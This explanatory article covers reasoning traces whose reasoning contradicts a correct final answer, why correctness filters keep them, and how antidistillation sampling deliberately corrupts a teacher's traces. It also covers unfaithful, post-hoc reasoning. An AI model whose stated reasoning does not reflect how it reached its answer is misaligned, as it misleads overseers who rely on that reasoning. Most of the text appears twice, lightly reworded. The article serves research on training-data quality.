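# Reasoning traces that contradict their final answers, and how to filter them from training data

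## Reasoning traces, delimiters and what counts as a contradiction

A reasoning trace is the full text that a language model writes for one problem, made up of a chain of reasoning and then a final answer. In distillation, a teacher model writes traces for a large set of problems, and developers train a student model to reproduce them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can pass on a good part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of what it costs to train a comparable model from scratch.

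Developers who distil a model from reasoning traces assume that the reasoning in each trace leads to its final answer. It usually does, but in some traces the reasoning leads to a different answer, or to none, and the final answer is still correct. These traces are inconsistent, and a developer who checks only the final answer will include them in the training set. Ordinary models produce a few of them. A teacher can produce more when its decoding is altered so that it samples words from something other than its usual distribution. One example is antidistillation sampling, which favours words likely to harm a student model.

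### How a teacher writes a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it reads the problem and everything it has written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A decoding rule picks one token, the token joins the text, and the step repeats. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

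p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models follow. After a special opening token, the model writes a long passage of thinking in which it explores, backtracks and checks itself. A closing think tag ends this passage, and the model then writes a tidier solution with only the steps that matter and the answer.

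The closing think tag is a delimiter, the marker that separates reasoning from answer. A "Final Answer" heading can do the same job, and many prompts also ask for a box around the answer so that a script can find it. One trace may contain all of these at different places, which causes some trouble further on. For now, let r be everything before the delimiter and a everything after it. Grouping the product above into two parts gives

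p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The teacher samples its reasoning given the problem, then samples its answer given both the problem and the reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes the same two steps.

This equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any reasoning r and answer a, whether or not they make sense. The second factor is conditioned on both the problem x and r. The answer can therefore depend on r, but the factorisation doesn't require this, and a model can work out the answer from x alone.

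Models do some new reasoning after the tag and don't merely summarise the text before it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore split a response into three parts: the thinking draft, an optional explanation after it, and the answer. They edited the conclusions of drafts and then had six open models answer twice, once with room for an explanation and once immediately. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two answers differed in 29 to 51 percent of cases for five of the models and in 16 percent for the sixth, QwQ-32B. These rates do not carry over to ordinary traces, because models don't usually receive drafts with altered conclusions.

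### What the student learns to copy

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, give a typical recipe. They had a teacher, QwQ-32B, solve economics problems with its thinking inside think tags and its choice in a box. Then they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on the results. Each training target is a pair, the reasoning and the answer, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

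L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the student's weights. The sum runs over the tokens of the response and leaves out those of the prompt. With the factorisation above, the loss for one trace becomes

L(θ) = − log p_θ(r | x) − log p_θ(a | x, r)

The student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, and the loss is low if it gave the teacher's next token a high probability. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The first term falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's reasoning, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting the teacher's answer after that reasoning. No term compares the reasoning with the answer, so if the reasoning concludes one thing and the answer is another, the student lowers its loss by learning to write both, in that order.

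A correct final answer helps the student, but only weakly, because the loss counts every token equally and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. In a trace with 400 tokens of reasoning and 20 of answer, about 95 percent of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning.

A contradictory answer can also have a large effect on the weights. With the usual softmax output, the gradient on the target token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token, so tokens that already have a high probability hardly change the weights. An answer that clashes with the reasoning just before it is likely to have a low probability, at least early in training, which brings its gradient close to the maximum for a single token. Experiments are still needed to measure how much harm a given number of inconsistent traces does.

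### Three answers in one trace

Distinguishing three answers helps identify exactly what went wrong in a trace. The stated answer is the one written after the delimiter. The reference answer is the one in the dataset's answer key. The implied answer is the one a reader would reach from the reasoning alone, if there is one.

Identifying the implied answer takes some judgement. Xiong and colleagues define an extractor, a function that returns the conclusion explicitly stated in a piece of text. This is enough for many traces, but not when the reasoning stops one step early. In an example from *TrAC* (2026), a paper on estimating how far to trust a model's answers, the reasoning divides both sides of an equation by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, and the returned answer is 8. The reasoning leaves out the last step, but any reader would add the 2, so the implied answer is 10 and the stated answer is wrong.

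In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) define a contradiction by the answer a reader infers from the reasoning. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked people, and later a judging model, which multiple-choice option the remaining text supported. Respondents could also reply "inconclusive." That reply fits a trace Llama 3.3 70B wrote in Korean about the share of the world's population living in poorer countries, which is readable but implies no answer. The model writes that the share may be over 40 percent, that 40 or 55 would be possible choices, and that more data is necessary.

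### The painter trace

A trace in the appendix of Savani and colleagues' paper shows all three answers for a simple arithmetic problem. Noah, a painter, charges $60 for a large painting and $30 for a small one. Last month he sold eight large and four small, and this month he sold twice as much. Last month's sales were 8 × 60 + 4 × 30 = $600, so the reference answer for this month is 1,200.

The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote this trace at a temperature of 1.90. The decoding rule divides every log-probability by the temperature before it picks a token. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At 1.90, a token that was a hundred times as likely as its rival becomes only about eleven times as likely. The trace comes from the temperature baseline that Savani and colleagues compared with their own method, antidistillation sampling, so that method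 did not affect it. At this setting the teacher still got 69.9 percent of its answers right.

The reasoning begins by swapping the two quantities, so that Noah sells four large paintings for $240 and eight small ones for another $240. It adds these to get $480, doubles the sum, and concludes that "Noah's sales for this month are $960." The arithmetic is correct, and the swap is the only error.

Then the text starts over. After the line "Let's solve the problem step by step" it restates the problem, this time with eight large paintings and four small, takes $600 as last month's total, doubles it and boxes $1,200. This second attempt contains no mention of the $960 or of any need for correction. The text ends with a second "Final Answer" heading and 1200 in a box. That ending probably comes from the scoring procedure, in which the researchers appended such a heading and an open box to each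 finished trace and let the teacher continue for 32 tokens, a technique known as answer forcing.

The implied answer is 960, but the stated answer and the reference answer are both 1,200. A correctness filter keeps any trace whose stated answer matches the reference, so it keeps this one. The student then trains on the whole text and learns to write "four large paintings" when the problem gives eight, and to state 1,200 as the answer after concluding 960.

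It is unclear where the reasoning in this trace ends, because the appendix prints no closing think tag here, although it does in some other traces. The teacher's format would put the tag just before the restart, and with the cut there the trace is plainly inconsistent. With the cut at the first "Final Answer" heading, the reasoning contains both solutions, and a reader would probably go by the later one and call the trace consistent. The think tag is the better place to cut, since it marks where the model stops thinking and starts presenting a solution. But two people who cut at different markers could get different counts of inconsistent traces from the same dataset, even though the swapped calculation is in the training text either way.

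### What a correctness filter keeps

The painter trace follows one of seven possible patterns. The table lists all seven, using the same problem, whose reference answer is 1,200.

| Implied answer | Stated answer | How the answers relate | Consistent? | Correctness filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | All three agree | Yes | Keeps |
| 960 | 960 | Implied and stated agree, and both are wrong | Yes | Drops |
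| 960 | 1,200 | Only the stated answer matches the reference | No | Keeps |
| 1,200 | 960 | Only the implied answer matches the reference | No | Drops |
| 960 | 600 | All three differ | No | Drops |
| None | 1,200 | Nothing implied, stated answer right | No | Keeps |
| None | 960 | Nothing implied, stated answer wrong | No | Drops |

These are all the cases in which the trace states an answer. If a trace runs out of tokens before stating one, the filter has nothing to compare and drops the trace.

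The filter doesn't use the first column. It keeps every trace that states 1,200, whether the reasoning implies 1,200, 960 or nothing. Savani and colleagues' appendix also has a trace whose reasoning implies nothing, produced by antidistillation sampling on the same painter problem. It has scraps of text about fibre and XML and a refusal to help with painting charges before the closing tag, followed by a correct solution and 1,200. The filter also discards useful traces in which the reasoning is sound but the final line has a slip.

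Zhou and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to 1,800 problems. They compared the teacher's boxed choice with the answer key and kept the 868 items that matched. They describe this set as clean, but the filter checked only the boxed choice, and they do not report how many of the 868 have reasoning that supports it. Many of their questions are multiple-choice, which makes the problem a little worse because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, far more often than a blind guess at a numerical answer like 1,200.

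Ovalle and colleagues measured how often reasoning fails to support the final answer in six models from the Llama and Qwen families, using about 66,000 answers to factual multiple-choice questions in six languages. Among correct answers in English, between 0.57 and 2.03 percent came with reasoning that did not support them, depending on the model. For correct answers in Korean, the range was 6.28 to 8.91 percent. Wrong answers in English had unsupportive reasoning much more often than correct ones, between 3.4 and 12.9 percent of the time.

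A correctness filter therefore removes some inconsistent traces by accident, because inconsistency is more common among traces with wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, it would keep more than half of the inconsistent traces in both English and Korean. Out of 1,000 English traces, about 886 have the right answer, including 16 inconsistent ones, and about 114 have the wrong answer, including 12 inconsistent ones. The filter would drop 12 of the 28 inconsistent traces and keep 16. In Korean, it would drop about 47 of 117 and keep 70.

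I would not lean hard on the smaller rates.

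## Reasoning traces, delimiters and what counts as a contradiction

A reasoning trace is the full text that a language model writes for one problem, consisting of a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. In distillation, developers use one model, the teacher, to write traces for a large set of problems, then train another model, the student, to reproduce them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that this can pass on a good part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of what it costs to train a comparable model from scratch.

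The reasoning in a trace usually leads to the answer at the end, and distillation relies on this. In an inconsistent trace, the reasoning leads to a different answer, or to none, but the final line is still correct. A developer who checks only the final line will include such traces in the training set. Ordinary models produce a few of them. More can appear under altered decoding, where the teacher samples words from something other than its usual distribution. One example is antidistillation sampling, which favours words likely to harm a student.

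### How a teacher writes a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it reads the problem and everything it has written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A decoding rule picks one token, the token joins the text, and the step repeats. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

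p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models follow. The thinking starts with a special token and ends with a closing think tag. Between the two, the model explores, backtracks and checks itself at length. After the closing tag, it writes a solution with only the steps that matter and the answer.

The closing think tag is a delimiter, the marker that separates reasoning from answer. A "Final Answer" heading can do the same job, and many prompts also ask for a box around the answer so that a script can find it. One trace may contain all of these at different places, which causes some trouble further on. For now, let r be everything before the delimiter and a everything after it. Grouping the product above into two parts gives

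p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The teacher samples its reasoning given the problem, then samples its answer given the problem and the reasoning. The same two steps appear in *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency.

This equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any reasoning r and answer a, whether or not they make sense. The second factor conditions the answer on both r and the problem x. The answer can therefore depend on r, but the equation doesn't require this. The model can instead work out the answer from x alone.

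Models do some new reasoning after the tag. For this reason, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, split a response into three parts: the thinking draft, an optional explanation after it, and the answer. They edited drafts to end on a different conclusion, then had six open models answer twice, once with room for an explanation and once immediately. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two answers differed in 29 to 51 percent of cases for five of the models and in 16 percent for the sixth, QwQ-32B. These rates do not carry over to ordinary traces, whose conclusions have not been altered, but they show that the text after the tag does more than summarise the text before it.

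### What the student learns to copy

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, give a typical recipe. They had a teacher, QwQ-32B, solve economics problems with its thinking inside think tags and its choice in a box. Then they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on the results. Each training target is a pair, the reasoning and the answer, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

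L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the student's weights. The sum runs over the tokens of the response and leaves out those of the prompt. With the factorisation above, the loss for one trace becomes

L(θ) = − log p_θ(r | x) − log p_θ(a | x, r)

The student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, and the loss is low when the student gives the teacher's next token a high probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The first term of the loss falls as the student gets better at writing the teacher's reasoning, and the second falls as it gets better at writing the teacher's answer after that reasoning. No term compares the reasoning with the answer. If the answer contradicts the reasoning, the student lowers its loss by learning to write both, in that order.

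A correct final answer pulls the student in the right direction, but only weakly, because the loss counts every token equally and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. In a trace with 400 tokens of reasoning and 20 of answer, 95 percent of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning.

A contradictory answer can still affect training more than its length suggests. With the usual softmax output, the gradient on the target token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. Tokens with high probability therefore hardly change the weights. An answer that contradicts the reasoning just before it is likely to have low probability, at least early in training, so its gradient is close to the maximum of 1. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm a given number of inconsistent traces does.

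### Three answers in one trace

Distinguishing three answers helps describe exactly what went wrong in a trace. The stated answer comes after the delimiter. The reference answer comes from the dataset's answer key. The implied answer is the one a reader would reach from the reasoning alone, though the reasoning may not lead to one.

Finding the implied answer takes some judgement. Xiong and colleagues define an extractor, a function that returns the conclusion explicitly stated in a text. This is enough for many traces, but not when the reasoning stops one step early. In an example from *TrAC* (2026), a paper on estimating how far to trust a model's answers, the reasoning divides both sides of an equation by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, and the returned answer is 8. The number 10 never appears, but adding 2 to both sides gives x = 10, so the implied answer is 10 and the stated answer is wrong.

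In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) define a contradiction by what a reader thinks the trace supports. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked people, and later a judging model, which of the multiple-choice options the remaining text supported, allowing "inconclusive" as a reply. That reply fits a trace Llama 3.3 70B wrote in Korean about the share of the world's population living in poorer countries, which is readable but implies no answer. The model estimates that the share may be over 40 percent, suggests 40 or 55 as possible choices, and adds that it needs more data.

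### The painter trace

A trace in the appendix of Savani and colleagues' paper shows all three answers for a problem simple enough to check by hand. Noah, a painter, charges $60 for a large painting and $30 for a small one. Last month he sold eight large and four small, and this month he sold twice as much. Last month's sales were 8 × 60 + 4 × 30 = $600, and doubling that gives the reference answer, 1,200.

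The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, wrote this trace at a temperature of 1.90. The decoding rule divides every log-probability by the temperature before it picks a token. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At 1.90, a token that was a hundred times as likely as its rival becomes only about eleven times as likely. Savani and colleagues used temperature as the baseline for their own method, antidistillation sampling, so this trace was generated without that method. The teacher still got 69.9 percent of its answers right at this temperature.

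The teacher first swaps the two quantities, so it has Noah selling four large paintings for $240 and eight small ones for another $240. It adds these to get $480, doubles the sum, and concludes that "Noah's sales for this month are $960." Apart from the swap, the calculation is correct.

The text then starts over with the line "Let's solve the problem step by step". The teacher restates the problem, this time with eight large paintings and four small ones, takes $600 as last month's total, doubles it and boxes $1,200. It never mentions the $960 again or corrects it. The text ends with a second "Final Answer" heading and 1200 in a box. This ending probably comes from the scoring procedure, a form of answer forcing in which the researchers appended such a heading and an open box to each finished trace and let the teacher continue for 32 tokens.

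So the implied answer is 960, while the stated and reference answers are both 1,200. A correctness filter keeps this trace because its stated answer matches the reference. A student that trains on the whole text learns to write "four large paintings" for a problem that has eight, and then to answer 1,200 after concluding 960.

It is unclear where the reasoning in this trace ends, because the appendix prints no closing think tag, although it does in some other traces. The teacher's format would put the tag just before the restart, and a cut there makes the trace plainly inconsistent. If the cut is at the first "Final Answer" heading, the reasoning contains both solutions, and a reader would probably go by the later one and call the trace consistent. The swapped calculation is in the training text either way. The think tag is the better place to cut, since it marks where the reasoning stops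 and the presented solution starts. But two people who cut at different markers could get different counts of inconsistent traces from the same dataset.

### What a correctness filter keeps

The painter trace shows one of seven possible patterns. The table lists all seven for the same problem, whose reference answer is 1,200.

| Implied answer | Stated answer | How the answers relate | Consistent? | Correctness filter |
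| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | All three agree | Yes | Keeps |
| 960 | 960 | Implied and stated agree, and both are wrong | Yes | Drops |
| 960 | 1,200 | Only the stated answer matches the reference | No | Keeps |
| 1,200 | 960 | Only the implied answer matches the reference | No | Drops |
| 960 | 600 | All three differ | No | Drops |
| None | 1,200 | Nothing implied, stated answer right | No | Keeps |
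| None | 960 | Nothing implied, stated answer wrong | No | Drops |

These are all the cases in which the trace states an answer. If the teacher runs out of tokens before stating one, the filter has nothing to compare and drops the trace.

The filter ignores the implied answer, so it keeps every trace that states 1,200, whether the reasoning implies 1,200, 960 or nothing. Savani and colleagues' appendix also has a trace for the same painter problem with no implied answer, this one from antidistillation sampling. It has scraps of text about fiber and XML and a refusal to help with painting charges before the closing tag, then a correct solution and 1,200 after it. The filter also discards useful reasoning when a trace is sound except for a slip in the final line.

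Zhou and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to 1,800 problems. They compared the teacher's boxed choice with the answer key and kept the 868 items that matched, a set they describe as clean. The check covered only the boxed choice, so it could not show how many of the 868 have reasoning that supports that choice. Multiple-choice questions make the problem a little worse, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a blind guess at a number like 1,200 is almost never right.

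Ovalle and colleagues measured how often reasoning failed to support the final answer in about 66,000 responses by six Llama and Qwen models to factual multiple-choice questions in six languages. Among correct answers in English, between 0.57 and 2.03 percent had unsupportive reasoning, depending on the model. In Korean, the range was 6.28 to 8.91 percent. Wrong answers had unsupportive reasoning much more often, between 3.4 and 12.9 percent in English.

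A correctness filter therefore removes some inconsistent traces by accident, since inconsistency and error tend to go together, but for Llama 3.3 70B it would keep more than half of them in both English and Korean. Out of 1,000 English traces, about 886 have the right answer, and 16 of those are inconsistent; about 114 have the wrong answer, and 12 of those are inconsistent. The filter would drop 12 of the 28 inconsistent traces and keep 16. In Korean it would drop about 47 of 117 and keep 70.

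The smaller rates may be unreliable. On a sample of 24 traces, the judging model picked the same implied answer as the human annotators only 62.5 percent of the time, and its errors alone could produce a rate of 1 or 2 percent. One of the paper's printed examples appears to be such an error. In a question about population growth, the reasoning rejects option A and endorses option D, which is the stated answer, but the judge returned A. The Korean traces were also machine-translated into English before they were judged. The gap between languages is large enough that it may well be real, but the exact English figures are less certain.

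The rubric in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) has separate scores for the correctness of the final answer and the self-consistency of the trace. It includes a category for traces that have a correct answer but are unreliable because of a contradiction.

### Consistency, correctness and faithfulness

A trace is correct if its stated answer matches the reference. If the teacher had given the $960 it reached in its reasoning as its stated answer, the painter trace would be consistent but incorrect.

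A reasoning trace is consistent if the answer it implies matches the answer the model states, so a reader can judge consistency without an answer key. In one example from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question about an image and started its reasoning with a false claim about which side of an object faces the camera. The model chose the correct option, but its reasoning supported the opposite one. Many correct answers failed the consistency check when the reasoning began with a false claim. The models whose accuracy held up best had the most inconsistent traces, even without the false start.

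A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model recalls the painter problem's answer, 1,200, from training, then writes out 8 × 60 + 4 × 30 and doubles it. The trace is correct and consistent with the answer, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the arithmetic to get the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, classifies this as post-hoc rationalisation and treats it separately from whether the steps are correct.

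Papers use "faithfulness" and "consistency" in different ways. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between reasoning and answer, and say they are not testing the model's internal process. Xiong and colleagues count "draft-answer consistency" as one part of faithfulness, but they measure it on drafts whose conclusions they have changed. Their figure of 19.5 percent for QwQ-32B on GPQA therefore means that the model seldom adopted the changed conclusion, not that four in five of its ordinary traces contradict themselves. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank remarked that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its inner workings.

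A correctness filter is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that a step logically needs with the earlier steps that the model's predictions actually draw on. Reasoning is unfaithful to the extent that the predictions draw on anything other than the steps that are logically needed. Across mathematical and multi-hop problems, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently associated with wrong answers.

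When a trace contradicts its final answer, that is some evidence that the trace is unfaithful. The first passage of the painter trace concludes $960, so it cannot explain the final answer of 1,200. Agreement between a trace and its answer is not evidence that the trace is faithful, as the memorised answer shows. The memorised answer is much less of a worry for training data, though, because the student sees only the text, and a derivation that the teacher never used can still be a valid one to learn from. The painter trace exposes the student to a misreading of the problem, and it passes the filter because its final answer is correct.

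## How altered decoding changes the reasoning

The teacher mixed up Noah's large and small paintings while decoding at a temperature of 1.90, with no other unusual settings. Changing the temperature is the simplest way to alter decoding. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) adds one term to the same formula, and at high strength that term can fill a trace with nonsense.

### Temperature

Let p_T(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, given the problem and the text so far. At temperature τ, the decoding rule picks v with probability

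q(v) = (1/Z) · exp(log p_T(v) / τ)

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the teacher's distribution as it is. As τ approaches 0, the rule picks the most likely token every time.

High temperatures do much of their damage by raising the combined probability of many unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred wrong ones share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 1.90, the right token is still about 127 times as likely as any one of the wrong ones, but the chance of sampling a wrong token is now 44 percent. In experiments by Savani and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the teacher model still answered most problems correctly at 1.90, but its accuracy was only 27.9 percent at 2.26. It probably did well at 1.90 because a teacher gives many of its tokens a probability above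 0.99.

Temperature takes no account of what a token would do to a student. ADS does, so it needs an estimate of the harm.

### Deriving antidistillation sampling

Whoever runs the teacher doesn't know which student will train on its traces, so ADS uses a proxy student, a small model with weights θ_P that stands in for the real one. In their main experiments, Savani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and then trained a student from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B. They set aside 30 percent of the training problems and used the teacher to generate traces for them. Let ℓ(θ_P) be the proxy's loss on these held-out traces. If training on a token raises ℓ, that token has made the proxy worse at the task.

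Suppose the proxy trains on one token v and nothing else. A single gradient step of size η on the loss −log p_P(v) changes its weights to

θ_P⁺ = θ_P + η ∇log p_P(v)

Here p_P(v) is the proxy's probability for v, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the proxy's weights. The step makes v more likely. It also changes the held-out loss by

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ_P⁺) − ℓ(θ_P)

A positive Δ(v) means that training on v does harm. Computing Δ(v) this way is impractical because it takes a separate gradient and a separate run through the held-out traces for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a trace of 1,000 tokens would require 150 million runs.

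A small enough step changes the loss almost linearly. Dividing Δ(v) by η and letting η shrink to zero gives

lim Δ(v)/η = ⟨∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇log p_P(v)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is positive when the weight changes that make v more likely also raise the held-out loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ_P), or g for short, is the same for every token and position, so it only needs to be computed once, before the teacher starts generating text.

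The gradient of log p_P(v) still differs from token to token. To avoid computing it, Savani and colleagues use the symmetry of the inner product. The same number describes how ℓ changes when the weights move along ∇log p_P(v) and how log p_P(v) changes when the weights move along g. The change in log p_P(v) is easy to measure. Make two copies of the proxy, move one a short way along g and the other the same distance in the opposite direction, and compare the log-probabilities they give to v:

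Δ̂(v) = [log p(v; θ_P + εg) − log p(v; θ_P − εg)] / 2ε

One forward pass through a model gives its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so two passes give Δ̂ for every token at once. Moving along g raises the held-out loss, which makes one copy slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, while the other copy is slightly better. Δ̂(v) is therefore high for tokens that the worse copy is more likely to write than the better copy is.

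The paper's pseudocode uses a one-sided version, which compares the worse copy with the original proxy and divides by ε. Both versions approach the same value as ε shrinks, but the two-sided one usually converges faster. Savani and colleagues chose ε = 0.01. Much smaller values caused rounding errors because the models store numbers in 16 bits, and much larger ones made the linear approximation poor. Computing the derivative exactly gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower.

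The last step is to add the estimate to the temperature formula:

q(v) = (1/Z) · exp(log p_T(v)/τ + λΔ̂(v))

The strength λ controls how much the estimated harm affects sampling. At λ = 0, the rule is ordinary temperature sampling. Savani and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which by itself makes the teacher favor likely tokens more than usual.

The derivation covers one token and one very small step, so it does not guarantee that the estimate holds when a real student trains on whole traces several times. As a control, Savani and colleagues shuffled the values of Δ̂ among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys the information in it. They take the comparison as evidence that the real values contain information useful to the decoding rule.

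### One choice of token

Substituting the formula for Δ̂ into the rule gives a version that is easier to work with by hand:

q(v) ∝ p_T(v)^(1/τ) · (p₊(v) / p₋(v))^(λ/2ε)

Here p₊ is the worse copy of the proxy and p₋ is the better one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher has just written "8 × 60 =" while working on the painter problem and has only three tokens to choose from. The numbers in this table are invented, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

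| Token | Teacher | Worse copy | Better copy | Δ̂ | ADS, λ = 0.05 | ADS, λ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 | −2.5 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 240 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| fiber | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 54.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The worse copy is three times as likely as the better copy to write "fiber". At λ = 0.05 the exponent λ/2ε is 2.5, so the rule multiplies the teacher's probability of 0.01 by 3^2.5, or about 15.6. At λ = 0.10 the exponent is 5 and the multiplier is 243. Doubling λ raises the chance of "fiber" from 15 percent to 75 percent, even though the teacher and both copies of the proxy give it the lowest probability.

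The plausible mistake, 240, gets no boost because both copies give it the same probability. This partly reflects the numbers chosen for the table, but Δ can also vary more for rare tokens. The proxy's probabilities add up to 1, so the values of Δ, weighted by those probabilities, average to zero. A token with a proxy probability near 1 usually has a Δ close to zero, while a rare token can have a very large Δ without changing the average. The rule's only check on a nonsensical token is the low probability the teacher gives it.

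### From one token to a whole trace

The teacher makes a choice like this for every token it writes. If each choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a badly wrong token, a 1,000-token trace has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

Smaller changes to the decoding rule also add up over a trace, even if no single token looks odd. Each token picked under the altered rule has one probability under that rule and another under the ordinary rule, and the natural logarithms of the ratios between them add over the trace. If these logarithms average only 0.01 per token, they total 10 after 1,000 tokens, and a typical trace is then about 22,000 times as likely under the altered rule as under the ordinary one.

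Each altered token also affects the ones after it. When the teacher has to continue from "8 × 60 = fiber", its own distribution changes before ADS adds anything. It has probably seen little text like this, so it is likely to be less sure of what comes next, which makes its choice of token easier for ADS to change. The proxy receives the same damaged text. Repetition can also reinforce itself, since language models tend to continue a pattern that has already appeared several times. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) includes an ADS trace that reads acceptably for a few sentences and then repeats a single character.

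A teacher can also recover, because the problem and any sensible reasoning it wrote earlier are still in its context. Several traces that Savani and colleagues printed contain such recoveries.

### Three traces from antidistillation sampling

The appendix to Savani and colleagues' paper has an ADS trace at each of three strengths. The mildest uses λ = 0.00248, at which the teacher answered 82.0 percent of problems correctly. In the problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice that. The teacher adds 50, 15 and 30 to get 95, then calculates that she needs $5 more. It writes "1000 minus 95" at one point but immediately corrects it. The text degrades at the end, where it calls her "Stingy Betty" and includes the unrelated word "beverage". The answer implied by the reasoning and the stated answer are both 5, so the trace is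 consistent.

The ADS version of the painter trace uses λ = 0.00357, a setting at which the teacher's accuracy was 70.8 percent. The text before the correct solution contains no reasoning about the problem and mentions none of its quantities, such as 600 or 1,200. It includes the line "Aldo drinks fiber" and a refusal to help that gives the teacher's main role as providing XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other over a network.

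The third trace comes from a much stronger setting, λ = 0.00650, where accuracy was down to 28.4 percent. In the problem, each bird eats 12 beetles a day, each snake eats 3 birds, each jaguar eats 5 snakes, and the forest has 6 jaguars, so the correct answer is 6 × 5 × 3 × 12 = 1,080 beetles. The trace begins with fragments about alcohol and rodents, followed by long runs of Chinese characters, the word "FRAME", and the name Raymond. The teacher twice writes that it will go step by step, and both times produces nonsense again. Near the end, it returns to the jaguars and sets out a plan in broken English. It calculates that they eat 30 snakes and writes down 30 snakes times 3 birds, but doesn't finish the multiplication. A "Final Answer" heading and a boxed 1080 come immediately after.

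This last trace is harder to classify than the painter trace. A reader could arrive at 1,080 by following the plan and taking the 12 from the problem, so the reasoning isn't entirely empty. But it leaves out two multiplications, and it seems to have been cut off. The closing think tag comes after the boxed answer, which suggests that the teacher was still generating its reasoning when it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens and the scoring procedure appended the heading.

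The temperature trace for the same problem comes from a setting where the teacher's accuracy was almost the same, at 27.9 percent. That trace is also messy, with invented words such as "Snorkies" and a last calculation of 6 × 5 = 30 before the boxed 1080. Yet it keeps returning to jaguars, snakes and birds, and most of its wandering is about how to set up the problem. Two settings with similar accuracy can evidently produce very different text, though one pair of traces from an appendix can't show how typical the difference is.

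Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, ran ADS themselves and also found correct final answers after reasoning full of meaningless tokens, odd fragments and switches of language. They named this "anti-distillation hacking" and concluded that the teacher's accuracy is not enough to judge an anti-distillation method.

### How often the text breaks down

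To measure the damage to the reasoning, Hartman and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher to generate ordinary traces and ADS traces for 2,470 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with λ = 0.11 and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary traces | ADS traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 1,307 | 1,535 |
| Mean number of repetition tokens | 0.6 | 628 |
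| Mean longest run of a single token | 1.7 | 281.6 |
| Degenerate traces | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Traces that end in a loop | 0.1% | 51.0% |
| Traces cut off at the token limit | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| Traces with a correct answer | 56.0% | 36.3% |

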